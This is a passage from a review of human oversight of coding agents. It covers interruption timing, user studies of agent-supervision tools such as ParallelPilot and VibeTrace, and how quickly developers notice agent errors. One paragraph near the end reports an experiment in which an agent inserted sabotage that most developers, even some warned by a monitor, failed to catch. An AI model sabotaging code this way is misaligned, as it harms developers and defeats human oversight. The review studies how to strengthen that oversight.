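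Timing is only one way to make an interruption less annoying. In *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*, Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007) tested whether a notification should attract more attention when its content is more useful. They measured how quickly people noticed ten visual signals and chose three with clearly different detection times. They then either matched the signal to the usefulness of the message or used the same signal every time. Matching made people less annoyed and made the interruptions seem more beneficial, but had no significant effect on workload or performance.

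The table applies the idea to the sales report. Nobody has tested these particular settings.

| Message | Example | Alert | When to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that blocks the work | "Which database holds the sales figures?" | A notification that stays until the developer answers | At the next breakpoint of any kind, with a short maximum wait |
| A question that doesn't block it | "Should the totals include refunds? I've assumed so for now." | A small marker on the agent's window | At a larger breakpoint, or with the next blocking question |
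| A note for later | "Two old reports use a different currency." | None | In the final report |

Most progress reports belong in the last row, except those that might change what the developer does next, such as news that the job will take five hours instead of one.

Blocked work isn't always urgent. If the agent is stuck on a report that nobody needs until next week, a loud alert gains little. The harness should therefore choose alerts based on the harm a delay would do, as well as whether the agent has stopped. It also shouldn't leave the choice entirely to the agent, because a developer who gets urgent alerts about minor matters will learn to ignore them all.

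The right level of interruption can change while a message waits. The question about refunds is minor while the agent can still build the rest of the report, but once every remaining step depends on the answer, the harness should replace the small marker with a notification.

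## Which designs for supervising agents have been tested with developers?

Developers have tried only a few designs for supervising agents, mostly in sessions of an hour or two. The designs helped people follow what agents were doing, and in one study developers finished more work. None of the studies showed that developers became better at correcting an agent while it worked.

Two earlier systems centre on a plan that the person and the agent edit together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general agent for web tasks and coding, and *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists. Three newer systems date from 2026. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a diagram. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for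 several coding agents. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a second chat for use while an agent works.

| System | What the person sees | What the person can change | When the agent pauses | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | A plan, its progress and the agent's browser | The plan, the agent's instructions and the browser itself | For approval of the plan, before risky actions and when stuck | 12 people, on web tasks |
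| Cocoa | A plan inside a document, with each step's results | The steps, who does each one, and the results | At any step the person has kept, or after every step | 16 scientists, 7 of them for a further week |
| VibeTrace | A diagram of every action | The run from any earlier action onward | When it has a question or needs permission | 8 people, plus 20 who only read diagrams |
| ParallelPilot | The status of each agent | The division of work, and each agent through its own terminal | When it has a question or has finished | 16 developers |
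| Sidecar | Decisions the agent has made, and ideas to explore | The next message to the agent | As it would without Sidecar | 16 technology workers, half of them building web apps |

### Planning before and during the work

Magentic-UI proposes a plan in plain sentences and waits for the person to edit or accept it. Once the work starts, the person can pause the agent, write to it or take over its browser. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always need approval, while scrolling never does. A second model determines whether other actions, such as clicking a button, need approval.

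Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with the user, who had notes on how to solve each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the user also supplied an answer whenever the agent had none, which happened in 18% of the tasks. Those answers could account for up to 18 points of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user never interrupted the agent, so the test doesn't measure the effect of interruptions.

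The 12 real users each ran three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and collecting tuna recipes. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four wanted to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there, especially when the error had occurred while they weren't watching. Three were annoyed when the agent asked them to approve a change of plan they had just requested.

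In Cocoa, the person assigns each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves. The agent works until it reaches one of the person's steps, so it pauses at coarse breakpoints the person chose in advance. The person can also run one step at a time or click "Pause after this step". If they correct the result of a finished step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a search, the agent can redo the later steps using the correction.

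Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat that used the same agent. The 16 scientists found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ reliably. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% asking for corrections in the chat. Some ran one step at a time because correcting a step late would mean having to rerun everything after it. Others let the agent continue and accepted that risk.

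In the lab study, most of the scientists gave the agent nearly every step, partly to see what it could do. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, often ones involving strategic decisions. A single session may therefore be a poor guide to where people want an agent to pause.

### Going back to an earlier action

VibeTrace lets users of a coding agent change a finished step and continue from there, which four of Magentic-UI's users asked for. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In its record of a run, each request has a tab, each subtask within the request has a card, and each action on the card has a symbol. A larger symbol means the action took longer, and a red one means it failed. Clicking a symbol opens the matching part of the conversation.

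The user can comment on a subtask, judge the final result, or fork the run, which means choosing an earlier action and continuing from there with a new instruction. In one case, a user asked for a web app that suggests meals, and the agent picked a visual style without consulting them. The user forked the run just before the agent started building, which preserved an earlier discussion of the app's features. On the new branch, the agent asked about the design first. The old branch remained visible in gray for comparison.

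Yan and colleagues wanted users to be able to modify, replace or reject individual actions while keeping valid work. A fork keeps the work before the chosen action, but the agent has to redo everything after it, including the valid parts. Forking resembles returning to a checkpoint and has similar limits on what it can undo.

VibeTrace also turns corrections into rules for later tasks, which it calls skills. A language model scores each correction on whether it is reusable, informative and safe. It then writes a rule that specifies when it applies, what the agent should do differently and how the agent should proceed. A further check discards rules that seem incorrect or unlikely to save effort. The meal-app correction became a rule to confirm the visual style with the user before building any web interface, and the agent followed it in a later project. This regular check-in saves a rebuild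 when the user cares about the style, but is an unnecessary interruption when they don't.

The system's three evaluations tested different parts of it:

- Reading: 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs. They got 95% right with the diagrams and 76% right with OpenCode's text logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.
- Reusing corrections: an agent learned rules from 30 bug reports and then attempted 20 others, five times each. Its success rate was 68%, compared with 65% without the rules. Average cost fell by 15.5% and time by 14.5%.
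- Using the whole system: eight people completed two projects and rated its usability at 86 out of 100.

The reading test gives the strongest result, but people were reading a finished run and knew from each question what to look for. Someone watching a live run has to suspect a problem first. In the second test, three extra successes in 100 attempts could easily be chance. The corrections also came from software rather than people, as a fixed hint sent whenever the benchmark's own tests failed, and a developer wouldn't have those tests. The eight people who could fork a run had no other tool to compare it with, so it is unknown whether forking works better than a steering message.

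### Supervising several agents at once

ParallelPilot starts with a set of tickets, each describing a separate piece of work. A language model identifies tickets that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which ones agents can do at the same time. After the developer adjusts this plan and starts the agents, a dashboard shows a card for each ticket. The card blinks yellow when an agent needs attention and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer answers or corrects an agent by opening its terminal.

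The 16 developers worked on one project with ParallelPilot and another without it, and the order varied between participants. Each project had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Without ParallelPilot, developers could still open as many Copilot sessions as they liked. The ratings in the table are on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished | 4.19 | 5.69 |
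| Tickets finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Effort of tracking the agents | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Feeling of switching context instead of progressing | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Feeling of control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 63% is the increase in tickets per minute, while the number of tickets finished rose by 36%. The reduction in context switching is based on developers' own reports rather than a count of switches. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

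### Why didn't developers feel more in control?

ParallelPilot checks for four signs that an agent needs attention: it has finished, hit an error, asked a question or become stuck. An agent that has misunderstood the task may show none of these signs, because it keeps working. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The dashboard makes it easier to respond when agents need something, but gives little help in deciding when to interrupt one that appears to be doing well.

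A developer who suspects a mistake must also know enough about the work to write a useful correction. Some participants thought they knew less about the work when they used the dashboard. Two said that switching between sessions by hand had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. Another described "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Switching between tasks takes effort, but it may have kept these developers ready to intervene. This evidence comes from interviews, and Long and colleagues didn't test what participants knew about the code.

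The dashboard may still affect control, since a study with 16 people could have missed a modest improvement. The study also measured whether developers felt they had redirected the agents successfully, not whether the agents changed course.

### How waiting leads to more agents

Developers often can't tell how long an agent will take on a request they have just sent, which makes the wait hard to plan around. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, half of the requests took less than about 38 seconds, but one in ten took more than 6.4 minutes and one in a hundred took more than 44 minutes.

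Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents, who consistently said they opened more sessions because they were waiting. Running three at once was most common. One developer who ran five or six spent the waiting time supervising them instead, "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

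Developers can then miss when an agent needs input. The interviewees sometimes returned to a session to find it had been waiting for an answer. Of the 16 developers in the later experiment, 11 had previously missed changes in an agent's status, 10 had been unsure when to intervene, and 14 had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits from parallel agents.

Sidecar is designed to keep the user's attention on the first agent instead. It lists choices the agent made that the request left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. The user can discuss these in the side chat without disturbing the agent. The 16 participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 waits with it. The median wait was similar, at 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

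Participants felt their attention was less fragmented, and some noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the main task. Pu, Cai and colleagues designed the side chat to prepare messages for after the wait, so developers who notice a mistake sooner may not be able to correct it sooner.

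### Can one person notice errors in several agents?

These studies didn't measure how the number of agents affects the time a developer takes to notice an error. A simple calculation shows why the effect could be large. Suppose a developer looks at each agent in turn and recognizes any error as soon as they see it. For an error that begins at a random moment, the average delay before they see it is

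delay = d(n − 1)² / 2n

- n is the number of agents.
- d is the time the developer spends looking at each agent before moving on.

The chance that the developer is looking elsewhere when the error begins is (n − 1)/n. If they are, the average wait until they return is (n − 1)d/2. The values in the table are based on assumed times of one minute per look and ten seconds per agent step.

| Agents | Average delay | Steps taken before the developer sees the error |
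|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 1.5 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 4 |
| 5 | 96 seconds | About 10 |

In Shen and colleagues' study, failing runs typically reached the point of no return about six steps after the biggest setback. By that rough standard, a developer supervising three agents would often intervene in time, but one supervising five often would not. A good dashboard could shorten the delay only for errors it detects.

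Developers don't reliably recognize errors on sight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a single agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

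Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even with an explicit warning from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. Developers probably catch ordinary mistakes more often, because sabotage comes with a plausible cover story. Still, both experiments suggest that looking at an agent more often isn't enough if the developer checks only whether it seems to be making progress.

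Developers may use any time saved by easier tracking to run more agents instead of inspecting each one more closely. In the ParallelPilot study, they used about one more agent at peak.

### Weaknesses of the studies

The samples are small, and many participants worked for large technology companies. With only 20 minutes per project, developers could probably remember what each agent was doing without help, and they had little time to discover the consequences of an early mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which interviewed 17 developers, notes a similar problem in everyday use. Its participants delegated fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers brought their own tasks, which is more realistic, but each session lasted only 40 minutes.

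Novelty may have improved the ratings, since participants knew which tool was new. Unlike the short sessions, the test of Cocoa lasted a week, but it had only seven participants and no comparison tool. Enthusiasm can also fade within days, as it did in the JetBrains study of unrequested suggestions.

ParallelPilot's main results also measure speed more than quality. The researchers checked that each reported ticket matched an actual change in the code, but participants didn't have to review or merge that change. A developer who quickly accepted flawed work could therefore score better than one who stopped to correct it. Measuring the defects left in the finished code and the time needed to fix them would show whether the extra tickets were worth having.

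It is also unclear which part of ParallelPilot helped. It combined a planning model with logs and a dashboard, so the gain may have come from dividing the work better. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, particularly by asking about shared files and dependencies. This suggests that planning mattered, but the carryover may also have made the measured benefit smaller.

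Researchers have studied the timing of interventions even less. Mozannar and colleagues relied on informal use to adjust Magentic-UI's rule for asking for help, because they had no objective signal of the right time to interrupt someone. Cocoa's users chose whether to pause after each step, so differences between users could reflect the person or the task as much as the timing. Patel and colleagues compared several places to pause within one system, but a model wrote the guidance and no developer took part.

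Researchers could study timing by giving every developer the same dashboard and agents, then delivering the agents' questions immediately to some developers and at the next breakpoint in their work to others. To study corrections, they could plant an error at a known step in one agent's run and vary when the dashboard flags it. They would record how soon each developer stepped in, whether the agent changed course and whether the finished code worked.
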